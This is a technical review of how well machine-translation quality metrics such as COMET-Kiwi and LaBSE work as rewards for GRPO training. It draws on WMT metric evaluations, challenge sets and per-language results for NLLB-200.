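Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect that the reward limits how far training can go. They varied the penalty on drifting from the original model between 0 and 0.05, and the best Basque result changed by only 0.19 chrF++. They infer that the ceiling comes from the reward's limited ability to distinguish between translations, not from the penalty. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the reward, so something else could be responsible. If they are right, gains near the ceiling depend on how well the reward separates translations of similar quality, which an r calculated over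 the whole scale doesn't measure.

They also acknowledge that real training samples would be a stronger test than a constructed scale, and suggest measuring how much the reward varies within groups of these samples. That would show whether GRPO has any differences in reward to learn from. Someone would still have to read the translations to judge whether the higher-scoring ones are better.

### Real systems of varying quality

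*Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) uses output from real translation systems instead of constructed variants. Lo, Larkin and Knowles trained their own systems and saved copies at many points during training. The translations improve from near gibberish in early copies to passable in late ones. They chose between 6 and 12 copies per translation direction. The worst scored below 1 on BLEU and the best between 20 and 30. They then added the much better systems that other teams had submitted to WMT.

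Their test revealed problems that WMT's usual data, which comes mostly from strong systems, had hidden:

- A metric called MaTESe ranked some of the weak systems in reverse order.
- GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 to find errors, gave nearly every passage from the weak systems its lowest possible score. It could recognise bad output but could not rank it.
- Calibri-COMET22 gave two particular scores to more than 200 English–German passages each, although other metrics scored the same passages very differently. Most of these passages came from the weak systems.

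In GRPO, a metric that gives all bad translations the same score provides no learning signal until at least one candidate is good enough to score higher. This is the opposite of the blind reward's problem, and it would do the most harm at the start of training.

COMET-Kiwi had some trouble at the bottom of the scale too. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested six of their own systems on Japanese to Chinese and found that COMET-Kiwi and two other metrics had difficulty ranking the worst ones. They warn that this could affect systems trained with these metrics, "particularly in the early stages of training".

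This warning probably matters less for NLLB-200 than for a model trained from scratch. The worst system in *MSLC25* produced almost entirely unreadable text, whereas NLLB-200 already translates competently, and even its random samples get 30 chrF++ on Basque. However, the model is much weaker in some of the other languages, and some of its candidates there may be close to the quality level where COMET-Kiwi performed poorly.

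MSLC has limitations as a test of a GRPO reward. It mostly compares averages for whole systems, and a better system can still produce the worse translation of a given sentence. The ranks are also approximate, because Lo and colleagues ordered their systems by BLEU and spot-checked the result by hand. That is enough to separate gibberish from readable text but not to order two systems of similar quality.

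Without human ratings, it's also hard to tell how far apart the levels are. In the following year's edition, WMT's raters scored the best MSLC system in each translation direction. Those scores let Knowles and colleagues see that there might be a gap in quality between their systems and the submitted ones for English–German and English–Spanish, which they called a "missing middle". The six-level scale in the NLLB study could have a similar gap. Pearson's r treats the step from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the step from rank 5 to rank 6, but a reader might barely notice the first and find the second very large.

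### Deliberate errors

Other test sets pair a good translation with a copy that contains a known error. The metric should score the copy lower. This tests fine distinctions directly, because the two versions can be almost identical, and it shows which kinds of error the metric misses.

ACES covers the most languages of these sets. It contains 68 types of error in 146 translation directions, according to Lo and colleagues, and ranges from simple edits to errors that a metric can detect only with knowledge of the world. WMT's *Task description* for test-set contributors lists ACES and *MSLC25* as examples to follow. WMT now has a task in which metrics must identify error-free passages, which tests the top of the quality scale more directly than before.

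Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, also graded the errors by severity. They started with 1,000 machine translations into English from ten languages, corrected or replaced the bad ones, and made 35 kinds of change to them. Most of the changes fall into three levels:

- *Minor* errors leave the meaning clear, such as a repeated word or a missing full stop.
- *Major* errors lose some detail, for instance when "church" becomes "building".
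- *Critical* errors give the reader wrong information or remove something essential. In one example, a man who could not relieve his pain with medication becomes a man who could not relieve his pleasure.

Another graded test compares how much a metric's score changes at each of these levels. Karpinska and colleagues tested 14 metrics, and those based on neural networks did much better overall than those that count matching words. But the score from COMET-QE, an older metric related to COMET-Kiwi, changed more for repeated or misspelled words than for a wrong name or even a completely unrelated translation.

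GRPO compares candidates with different errors, so its reward needs to rank errors by severity. Suppose one candidate repeats a word and another names the wrong person. COMET-QE could correctly score both below a perfect translation but still put the repeated word last, and training would then favour the candidate with the wrong name. The severity levels in *DEMETR* are useful because a test that only compares each damaged translation with its undamaged version would miss this problem.

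The result is only indirect evidence about COMET-Kiwi, which has a different design and more training data. *DEMETR* also covers only translation into English, while the NLLB study translates out of English. Most sentences in *DEMETR* contain one added error, whereas a weak sample from NLLB-200 may have several that interact.

### A harder test

The best test would use translations like the ones GRPO compares. The researcher would sample candidates from the policy at its training temperature, ask people to rate several for each source sentence, and rank them by those ratings. This would avoid having to create errors artificially or assume that the human reference is always best. In WMT's 2020 evaluation, professional raters scored one human translation below another, so a translation can be better than the reference.

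The result would be the share of neighbouring pairs that the reward and the raters put in the same order. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure, but they count all pairs in a group, including ties. On their measure, the largest version of COMET-Kiwi averaged 60.2% over six test sets, against 40.0% for random scores. One of those sets is especially relevant to the top of the scale because it pairs an expert human translation with the best of four machine translations, for sentences full of idioms, slang and specialist terms. COMET-Kiwi scored the expert's version higher in 46.7% of cases, barely more than the 44.7% for random scores.

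Yang and colleagues chose those sentences for their difficulty and assumed that the expert was always right. The metric did considerably better on ordinary text, at 57.8% to 67.1%. Still, the graded test in the NLLB study also has a human translation at the top, and a strong overall correlation there is very little evidence that the metric can distinguish the human translation from a good machine translation. Yang and colleagues' other test sets suit our question better because they have human ratings, but they contain the output of different systems instead of samples from one policy.

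Part of the difficulty may be that COMET-Kiwi scores each candidate separately. When Yang and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro score translations one at a time, it ordered 56.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.1% when it was given the whole group together. When scored separately, candidates of clearly different quality often got the same top score, as they do from the blind reward.

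Researchers should also repeat the test on samples from later in training, since the policy may develop new faults. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on preferences between Chinese–English translations. It ordered 62.1% of pairs correctly, slightly more than COMET-Kiwi, but a policy trained on it tended to answer in English when asked for other languages. A ranking test can miss such a fault if none of its translations contain it.

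This test would not take very much rating time. With six candidate translations for each of 50 sentences, one rater could rate all 300 in less than three hours per language, at the 34 seconds per translation that Kocmi and colleagues measured for ESA. Individual ESA scores are noisy, so three raters would be better, at a total of about 8.5 hours. Candidates whose ratings don't clearly differ could be treated as tied. If every neighbouring pair were usable, the 250 pairs would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 60% to within about 6 percentage points. Testing all 13 languages before and after training would take about 220 hours, compared with about 340 hours to rate every candidate from a single short training run in one language.

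## Comparing the reward with human ratings

The NLLB study has no human ratings of the candidate translations that its reward compared during training. The closest evidence on COMET-Kiwi comes from WMT's yearly comparisons of metric scores with human ratings. The 2025 comparison did not include LaBSE, so this evidence covers only the COMET-Kiwi half of the hybrid reward.

### Measures of agreement

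Suppose a rater scores three translations of one sentence at 90, 70 and 70, and the reward scores them at 0.88, 0.80 and 0.78. The measured agreement between the rater and the reward depends on the statistic used to compare their scores.

Pearson's r, the measure from the graded quality test, is 0.98. It accounts for the size of the differences, but Lavie and colleagues point out that outliers can distort it and that it assumes a straight-line relationship between the two sets of scores.

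*Kendall's τ* uses only the order of the translations. It is the number of pairs that the rater and the reward rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here both rank the first translation above the other two, and the rater ties the remaining pair, so τ is (2 − 0)/3, or 0.67. A common variant, τ-b, partly adjusts for ties and gives 0.82. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) computes τ-b for each source passage and averages the results.

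*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of translation pairs for which the reward's scores match the rater's judgement: first better, second better, or tied. In the example it is 2/3, because the reward gives different scores to the two translations that the rater tied. COMET-Kiwi would nearly always get such pairs wrong, because its scores are so finely graded that two translations rarely score the same. In 2023 Deutsch and colleagues proposed *tie calibration*, which counts any score difference below a threshold as a tie and uses the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. If differences under 0.03 count as ties, accuracy in the example rises to 3/3.

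GRPO has no such threshold. The three rewards would produce advantages of +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, so training would penalize the third translation twice as much as the second, although the rater scored them the same. A metric can therefore have perfect calibrated accuracy and still differ from the human ratings in ways that affect training.

Calibration can also hide a metric's complete failure to rank translations. In one set of WMT ratings for English to Maasai, COMET-Kiwi and a probe that doesn't use the translation as input both scored 0.673. This is probably because the raters tied 67.3% of the pairs and calibration set the threshold so high that every pair counted as a tie for both COMET-Kiwi and the probe.

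All of these measures apply to single passages. To compare whole systems, WMT uses *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each pair of systems, it estimates how confidently the human scores favour one over the other, expressed as a p-value, and does the same for the metric's scores. Then

`SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)`

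Suppose human raters score system A clearly higher than system B, with a p-value of 0.02. A metric that also scores A higher, but with a p-value of 0.30 on the same test, gets 0.72 for the pair. Another that scores B slightly higher, with a p-value of 0.60, gets 0.42. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give them 1 and 0, which exaggerates the difference between two metrics that don't clearly separate the systems.

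### Same source or all sources

Researchers can compute Pearson's r or Kendall's τ over all the translations in a test set at once, or only over translations of the same source. If 20 systems each translate 100 passages, there are 1,999,000 pairs of translations, and only 19,000 of them, under 1%, share a source. A correlation over the whole test set therefore mostly reflects comparisons between translations of different sources, which GRPO never makes.

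It can also credit a metric for detecting hard sentences. The invented metric from earlier gave both translations of an easy sentence 0.85 and both translations of a hard one 0.35. It ranks four of the six pairs correctly, because every translation of the easy sentence was better than every translation of the hard one. But it ranks neither of the two pairs that share a source correctly, and only those pairs matter for GRPO.

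WMT includes a probe, Sentinel-src, that predicts a rating from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. It can still do well when comparisons pool different passages, if raters give hard passages lower scores. At the segment level, WMT25 compared only translations of the same source, and Sentinel-src scored 0.193.

The probe scores every pair as a tie, so its accuracy should equal the share of pairs that the raters tied, about 19%. A metric that assigned scores at random and never tied would get about half of the remaining 81% right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. The chance baseline for segment-level accuracies from WMT25 is therefore about 0.40, not zero or 0.5.

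### COMET-Kiwi at WMT22 and WMT25

COMET-Kiwi was released in 2022 and was one of the best reference-free metrics at WMT22, which helps explain why researchers chose it as a reward. Lavie and colleagues ran the same 2022 model again at WMT25, which covered 16 language pairs. The averages below are for the 14 pairs that had human reference translations.

| Metric | What it uses | System level (SPA) | Segment level (calibrated accuracy) |
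|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | Source, translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| chrF | Translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source, translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMET-Kiwi | Source, translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

At the system level, COMET-Kiwi did only slightly better than a probe with no information about the translations. Measured by ordinary pairwise accuracy, it ordered 51.5% of system pairs as the raters did, close to the 50% expected by chance. Excluding systems that were probably tuned on metrics improved its soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) only a little.

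GRPO depends more on the segment level, where COMET-Kiwi was clearly above the 0.40 expected from random scores. Without calibration, which can only raise a metric's accuracy, COMET-Kiwi would get at most 0.484. Dividing that by 0.81, the share of pairs that the raters didn't tie, suggests that it ranked at most about 60% of those pairs correctly. The same estimate for chrF is at most 69%. Both figures are rough because they combine averages over 14 languages.

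A reward that is right 60% of the time can still improve a policy if its errors are random. It is more troubling that the Sentinel-cand probe agreed with the raters slightly more often than COMET-Kiwi did, because Sentinel-cand has no access to the source and so can't measure whether a translation is faithful. A metric can evidently reach COMET-Kiwi's level of agreement by scoring only how well the translation reads.

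COMET-Kiwi does take some account of the source, since the tests with worthless output showed that it gives very low scores to fluent but unrelated sentences. But even though Sentinel-cand learned from WMT ratings up to 2022 and COMET-Kiwi's WMT ratings stop at 2019, the result suggests that COMET-Kiwi makes poor use of the source when comparing plausible translations. The hybrid reward includes LaBSE to make up for this weakness, though LaBSE's own agreement with human ratings was fairly low in the studies of Indian languages.

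COMET-22 learned from the same ratings, so comparing it with the reward gives some idea of what a reference contributes. COMET-22 scored 0.183 higher at the system level and 0.055 higher at the segment level. But a metric can agree well with human ratings without a reference. GEMBA-v2, which prompts a small version of GPT-4.1, was reference-free and had the third-highest segment-level score in the table.

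A poor reference translation can also make a metric less accurate. In three of the language pairs, raters ranked the human reference low among the systems. chrF's system-level agreement with the raters was on average 0.152 lower in those pairs than in the five where they ranked the reference first.

### Reasons for caution about WMT25

Lavie and colleagues were surprised that simple metrics like chrF did so well and say that the result needs further analysis. They suggest several possible causes:

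- They had deliberately chosen source texts that are difficult to translate.
- The passages were long, more like paragraphs than sentences, so there were fewer of them per language pair.
- Many of the language pairs were new to WMT, and the quality of the translations varied more than in earlier years.

Most of these differences probably make COMET-Kiwi look worse than it would in the NLLB study, whose training data was single sentences from the news. The difference in languages probably does not, because the NLLB study also included several languages with little rating data.

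WMT also had people rate only half of the passages, choosing those that the systems had translated most differently. This avoids paying people to rate near-identical translations, but it may make the comparisons easier than those between similar candidates in GRPO.

Another caveat is that the main results rely on one set of human ratings. For most language pairs, WMT collected a second set, but it arrived too late for the full analysis. Lavie and colleagues do list the results for each language pair against the second set, and averaging them over the 12 pairs that also have references gives nearly the same picture:

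| Metric | System level, second ratings | Segment level, second ratings |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.777 | 0.568 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.580 | 0.506 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.532 | 0.493 |

COMET-Kiwi's low ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of raters. It is harder to tell how far its success at WMT22 still applies, because although the model is the same, the translation systems, the languages and the length of the passages have all changed.

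### Side-by-side ratings at WMT26

WMT26 (2026) introduced *contrastive ESA*, a rating method closer to what GRPO does, in which raters see three translations of the same passage at once. Seeing the translations together should reduce score differences caused by changes in a rater's mood or standards between occasions. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, a paper on one of the competing metrics, point out that the method is new to WMT and that its scores may differ from those of earlier years.

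The segment-level statistic also changed, to *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced. For each pair of translations of the same source, PDP takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then calculates one Pearson correlation over all pairs. Subtracting removes anything that depends only on the source, such as its difficulty. Unlike pairwise accuracy, PDP also measures whether the metric gives larger score differences to pairs that differ more in quality.

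PDP still doesn't weight differences in quality exactly as GRPO does. Pairs with large differences have the most influence on the correlation, so a metric can score well by getting the obvious cases right. In GRPO, a group of nearly equal translations can affect the policy as much as one that ranges from good to terrible.

The results appeared in a findings paper by Lavie and colleagues, which Machine Translate, a reference site for the field, lists with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, reprints some of the figures for WMT26's eight priority translation directions:

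| Metric | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, without a reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

COMET-Kiwi had the lowest scores of the eleven metrics in that selection, at both levels. Its SPA was much higher than in 2025, but COMET-22 and chrF also scored much higher, so the change probably has more to do with the languages, systems and ratings than with COMET-Kiwi. The segment-level figures can't be compared with those from WMT25 because they use a different statistic.

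The 2026 references were also unusual because they came from machine translations that people had corrected, or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. This makes chrF results harder to interpret, since chrF may favour systems whose wording resembles the machine translation behind the reference.

Gemini's strong result matters more for choosing a reward. At WMT25, general-purpose language models did poorly on single passages: GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 and Claude 4 scored 0.352. A year later, Gemini 3.6 Flash was well ahead of chrF. Better models, side-by-side ratings and the new statistic could each have contributed. Whatever the cause, a reference-free metric can clearly improve on COMET-Kiwi's low agreement with human ratings.

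### How closely people agree

No metric can match human ratings perfectly, because raters don't match one another. We can estimate a ceiling from the correlation of 0.48 between two groups of ESA annotators. If each score is the translation's true quality plus random error, and the errors of different raters are independent, then a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with one rater's scores at

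`√0.48 ≈ 0.69`

Averaging three raters' scores raises the highest correlation a metric can reach to about 0.86, because some of the random error cancels out. A low correlation with a single rater may therefore be due as much to random error in that rater's scores as to flaws in the metric.

The same assumptions give a ceiling for pairwise comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters who correlate at 0.48 put about 66% of pairs of translations in the same order, and a perfect metric agrees with one of them on about 74%. COMET-Kiwi's 60% or less at WMT25 is well below that ceiling, while chrF's 69% or less could be fairly close to it. The comparison is approximate because the 0.48 comes from another year's data and partly reflects differences between easy and hard sources. If raters agree less about translations of the same source, the ceiling is lower.

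*Hy-MT3* provides a more direct measurement. Ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each of 217 source texts. English translation experts then revised and averaged the scores to produce a reference score for each translation. Annotators ranked two translations of the same source in the same order as the reference scores only 54.7% of the time on average, and the best annotator did so 61.3% of the time. *Hy-MT3* acknowledges that the test may favour the annotators, because their scores went into the reference scores. But giving two translations the same score probably counted as a disagreement, which would lower these percentages.

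Tencent's automatic judge, TransRubric, reached 59.9%, higher than seven of the ten annotators. A program can score higher than an individual rater without understanding translation better than people do, because the reference scores average out individual errors and the program only has to be closer to that average than the rater is.

*Hy-MT3* also reports that TransRubric is more consistent than the human annotators. The ten annotators' scores for one translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. But the human figure measures disagreement between different people, while TransRubric was only compared with itself. Part of the human spread also comes from some raters being stricter than others, which doesn't affect which of two translations a single rater prefers.

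Consistency has limited value in a reward. COMET-Kiwi always gives the same translation the same score, so its standard deviation on this test would be zero, but it also repeats its errors. Ten human raters would disagree more, but they would be less likely to all err in the same direction.

### Judging the candidates together

Yang and colleagues argue that scoring candidates separately, as COMET-Kiwi does, is the wrong design for GRPO, because small differences are hard to detect without a comparison. In one of their examples, a Chinese notice offers a discount that lets customers pay 75% of the price. When the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored two translations separately, it gave both "75% off" and "25% off" the full 10 points. When it scored them together, it gave "75% off" 1 point and the correct translation, "25% off", 10.

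When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored candidate translations one at a time, it gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the test set. The range fell to between 22% and 40% when it judged the whole group at once.

A large model like Gemini would be too slow and expensive to use at every training step, so Yang and colleagues trained a smaller one, the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM). They started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and about 18,800 Chinese–English examples, each with two to four candidate translations that Gemini had ranked against each other. They first trained GRRM to imitate Gemini's comparisons, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that was largely the share of pairs it put in the right order. GRRM writes a comparison of the candidates, then gives a ranking and a score for each one.

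On average over six test sets, GRRM ranked 64.4% of pairs correctly, against 60.2% for the largest version of COMET-Kiwi. That average mixes five human-rated sets with the challenge set of idioms and slang, and separating the two kinds of test gives a different picture:

| Judge | Candidates scored | Average of five human-rated sets | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 39.1% | 44.7% |
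| COMET-Kiwi, largest version | Separately | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separately | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Together | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| GRRM | Together | 62.5% | 73.9% |

GRRM outperformed COMET-Kiwi only on the challenge set. On the translations that people had rated, COMET-Kiwi was very slightly ahead of GRRM, and well ahead of Gemini when Gemini also scored candidates separately. Gemini may have done worse partly because it gives whole-number scores and so produces many ties, a problem COMET-Kiwi does not have. The case for judging candidates together is therefore strongest for language models and for difficult texts.

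The human-rated sets were also easier than a typical GRPO group. Yang and colleagues kept at most four candidates per source and always included those with the highest and lowest human scores, to avoid groups with nearly identical ratings. Twelve samples from one policy could easily receive nearly identical ratings, especially late in training.

A metric can also compare candidates two at a time. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, in *PEAR* (2026), trained a reference-free metric that takes a source and two translations and predicts which translation humans would score higher and by how much. On WMT24 data it did better than metrics trained in the same way to score single translations. However, comparing every pair in a group of 12 candidates would take 66 evaluations, whereas scoring each candidate separately would take 12.

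Yang and colleagues found that this kind of context doesn't always help. COMET-poly, a relative of COMET-Kiwi that can use another translation when scoring one, got 66.6% on the challenge set but only about 51% on the human-rated sets. They had to adapt it to their test by giving it a randomly chosen second candidate, which may have hurt its results.

### From ranking accuracy to training

Yang and colleagues also used several of these metrics as rewards in GRPO, starting each time from the same version of Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced the largest COMET-Kiwi model with a smaller one to save computation. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the resulting translations from 0 to 100 using a human reference translation.

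| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| BLEURT (uses a reference) | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Preference model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

COMET-Kiwi worked as a reward in all three columns, although its agreement with human ratings is modest. GRRM did better, but its lead is less certain than it looks, because GRRM was trained on one language model's rankings and another language model did the scoring. The two models may share biases that people don't have. BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, scored the policy trained on COMET-Kiwi higher than the one trained on GRRM for Chinese to English (68.7 against 67.4), but lower for the seven other languages.

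The policy trained on the preference model in the table tended to answer in English. That preference model ranked 62.8% of pairs correctly on the five human-rated sets, the same as the largest COMET-Kiwi. But training on it slightly lowered the score for the seven other languages, while training on the smaller COMET-Kiwi raised that score by almost 10 points.

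## Checking the reward language by language

A reward can look good on average but fail completely in one language. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained a separate adaptation of NLLB-200 for each target language, so a reward that works well in Turkish doesn't help a run in Tibetan. The table gives their graded test results for each language, with the best COMET-Kiwi results at the top. As before, −1 is ideal.

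| Language | Family | LaBSE | Hybrid reward | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Turkic | −0.888 | −0.940 | −0.950 |
| Swahili | Bantu | −0.904 | −0.945 | −0.948 |
| Basque | None known | −0.895 | −0.947 | −0.947 |
| Belarusian | Slavic | −0.906 | −0.958 | −0.940 |
| Arabic | Semitic | −0.923 | −0.964 | −0.937 |
| Polish | Slavic | −0.887 | −0.949 | −0.932 |
| Bengali | Indo-Aryan | −0.918 | −0.943 | −0.930 |
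| Czech | Slavic | −0.897 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Simplified Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | −0.890 | −0.887 | −0.877 |
| Traditional Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | −0.892 | −0.885 | −0.866 |
| Japanese | Japonic | −0.880 | −0.864 | −0.836 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | −0.942 | −0.929 | −0.813 |
| Tibetan | Sino-Tibetan | −0.890 | −0.872 | −0.119 |

LaBSE is much more consistent across languages, and its best result is for Yoruba, one of COMET-Kiwi's worst. For Tibetan, LaBSE reaches −0.890 on the same translations that COMET-Kiwi could not rank, so the problem is COMET-Kiwi, not the test material.

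LaBSE alone does better than the hybrid in the bottom five rows, and COMET-Kiwi alone does slightly better in Turkish and Swahili. Most of these differences are under 0.02, which is too small for this test to justify choosing different weights for each language.

Even on Tibetan, the hybrid is only 0.018 behind LaBSE, although half of it has almost no relationship to quality. This is probably because COMET-Kiwi's Tibetan scores hardly vary. If the two scores share nothing except their link to the quality rank, a hybrid result of −0.872 implies that COMET-Kiwi's scores vary about a quarter as much as LaBSE's. (Other plausible assumptions give anything from a tenth to two fifths.)

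The test favours the hybrid here because the candidates range from a human translation to nonsense, so LaBSE's scores vary widely. Those scores will usually vary less among samples from one policy. COMET-Kiwi's nearly random differences may not shrink as much, and they would then have more influence on the ranking.

The results for Japanese and Chinese are harder to explain, because both languages have far more text and translation data than Basque or Swahili. The test itself may be the cause. The four languages with the weakest hybrid results, Japanese, Tibetan and the two forms of Chinese, are the only ones in the study that don't put spaces between words. If the procedure for degrading the translations relied on spaces, it would have worked differently in these languages. This is a guess, but it is a reason to be cautious about differences between languages. Comparing two metrics within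 one language is safer, because both scored the same six versions of each sentence.

### Language family or training data

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute COMET-Kiwi's weaker results to the underrepresentation of some languages in its training data. They also suggest adding reward components for particular language families, but their results don't group by family. Tibetan and Chinese are both Sino-Tibetan, yet COMET-Kiwi gets −0.119 on Tibetan and about −0.87 on Chinese. Swahili and Yoruba are both Niger-Congo languages, and their results are −0.948 and −0.813. Basque, which has no known relatives, is near the top of the table. A Sino-Tibetan component that learned mostly from Chinese would probably do little for Tibetan.

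The languages each encoder was trained on are a better explanation. COMET-Kiwi's encoder, InfoXLM, builds on an earlier network called XLM-R, which was trained on web text in about 100 languages. Those languages probably include Basque and Swahili but not Tibetan or Yoruba, whereas LaBSE's 109 languages probably include all four. If so, COMET-Kiwi's regression head has to predict the quality of Tibetan and Yoruba translations from the output of an encoder that wasn't trained on either language.

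*AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) provides more direct evidence that the encoder matters. It compares COMET-style metrics built on different encoders, including AfroXLM-R, which is adapted to African languages. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, the ratings used to train AfriCOMET came from non-African languages, so the metric's advantage on African languages has to come mainly from the encoder. These are the correlations with human ratings for translation from English:

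| Target language | Metric with InfoXLM | Metric with AfroXLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.312 | 0.551 |
| Hausa | 0.473 | 0.682 |
| French | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.498 | 0.526 |

Changing the encoder adds more than 0.2 for Igbo and Hausa, but only 0.07 for French and 0.03 for Egyptian Arabic. With InfoXLM, the metric did worse on Igbo than chrF++ (0.475), which involves no training. The metrics built on these encoders compare the translation with a human reference as well as the source. COMET-Kiwi uses no reference, so it may depend even more on how well its encoder handles the language.

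### What the tokeniser leaves out

COMET-Kiwi does much better on Yoruba than on Tibetan. If its encoder trained on neither language, missing training data doesn't explain the difference, but the writing system may. Before a network can process a text, a *tokeniser* splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so the tokeniser can break it into letters and short pieces that also occur in other languages. If a script is missing from the vocabulary, the tokeniser may replace whole stretches of text with a single "unknown" symbol. The encoder could then receive almost the same input for two completely different Tibetan sentences, which would explain a correlation close to zero.

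Anyone planning a training run can check for this in a few minutes by running the metric's tokeniser on text in the target language and counting the unknown symbols. It would be sensible to do this before the graded test, because no weights or training settings can recover text that the encoder never receives.

A tokeniser can also lose subtler distinctions in scripts it does cover. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* means "husband" and *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle", and only a tone mark distinguishes them in writing. If a tokeniser stripped tone marks, the two words would become identical, and a metric built on it would have to give both translations the same score. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes two papers on such problems, Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul's *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes* and Salvin and Hingmire's *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*,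 which is about script bias in evaluating translations into Indic languages. Deleted characters are the more serious problem for GRPO, because a script bias that lowers every score in a language equally cancels within each group.

### The explanation for Arabic

Training the smaller NLLB-200 model brought almost no gain in Arabic. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues give three reasons: the model was already good at Arabic before this training, the news sentences used in the longer runs didn't suit the test, and COMET-Kiwi was trained mostly on Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages and cannot reliably score Arabic's word structure. Arabic forms words by fitting vowels and affixes around a root of consonants, so *kitāb* ("book") and *kātib* ("writer") share the root k-t-b.

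Their graded test shows no sign of such a problem. COMET-Kiwi gets −0.937 on Arabic, better than on Polish or Czech, which are Indo-European, and much better than on Chinese. The hybrid's −0.964 on Arabic is the best result for any language in the study, and the researchers cite the Arabic result in their appendix as support for combining the two metrics. In *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, the metric with COMET-Kiwi's encoder agreed with human raters slightly better on Egyptian Arabic than on French, which doesn't fit their explanation either.

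The explanation could still be right if the graded test is too crude to detect the problem. COMET-Kiwi might give a badly damaged Arabic sentence a low score but fail to penalise a verb in the wrong form. A researcher could test this by taking good Arabic translations, changing only the word forms, and checking whether the score falls as much as it does for similar errors in Czech. Until someone does, the strong baseline is the best supported of the three explanations, though other languages with strong baselines did improve.

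A WMT25 result seems at first to support the researchers' explanation. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Lavie and colleagues report a system-level agreement of 0.140 for COMET-Kiwi, against 0.466 for the probe that sees only the source. A figure this far below 0.5 means COMET-Kiwi tended to rank the systems in reverse. Excluding this pair would raise COMET-Kiwi's average over the 14 language pairs with references from 0.526 to 0.556. At the segment level, COMET-Kiwi scored 0.369 and the probe 0.370, so COMET-Kiwi added no useful information about the order of the translations.

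The likely cause is dialect rather than word structure. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic. COMET-Kiwi has no input that specifies the dialect, so it can give a fluent translation into the standard language a high score when the raters give it a score near zero. chrF, which had a reference, scored 0.847. GPT-4.1 scored 0.868 without a reference, but its prompt named the target language. The target in the NLLB study is Modern Standard Arabic, so a bias toward the standard language would do no harm there.

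### Catastrophic translations

Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics can detect *catastrophic* translations, which they define as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. In three of the languages they examined, the wrong variety or script was a major problem. Besides the confusion over Arabic, some systems translated into a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and some wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of the requested Cyrillic.

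For each metric, Lavie and colleagues chose the score threshold that best separated catastrophic translations from the rest. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that are flagged.

| Judge | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
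| COMET-Kiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Source-only probe | 76% | 18% | 8% |

COMET-Kiwi's 84% for Arabic looks like its best result, but it is actually the weakest of the three. The source-only probe gets 76% without any information about the translation, because catastrophic translations are so common in the Arabic data. If p is the share of translations that are catastrophic, simply flagging everything gives an F1 of

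`2p / (1 + p)`

An F1 of 76% corresponds to a p of about 61%. The same calculation gives about 10% for Bhojpuri and 4% for Serbian. (These shares are upper limits, because the probe may do a little better than flagging everything.)

We can therefore treat the probe's score as the floor and the second annotator's as the ceiling. COMET-Kiwi's score is about 36% of the way from floor to ceiling for Arabic, 67% for Bhojpuri and 60% for Serbian. It detects many catastrophic translations, and its average over all six languages is among the best for the automatic judges. It does worst where the bad translations are fluent sentences in a closely related variety.

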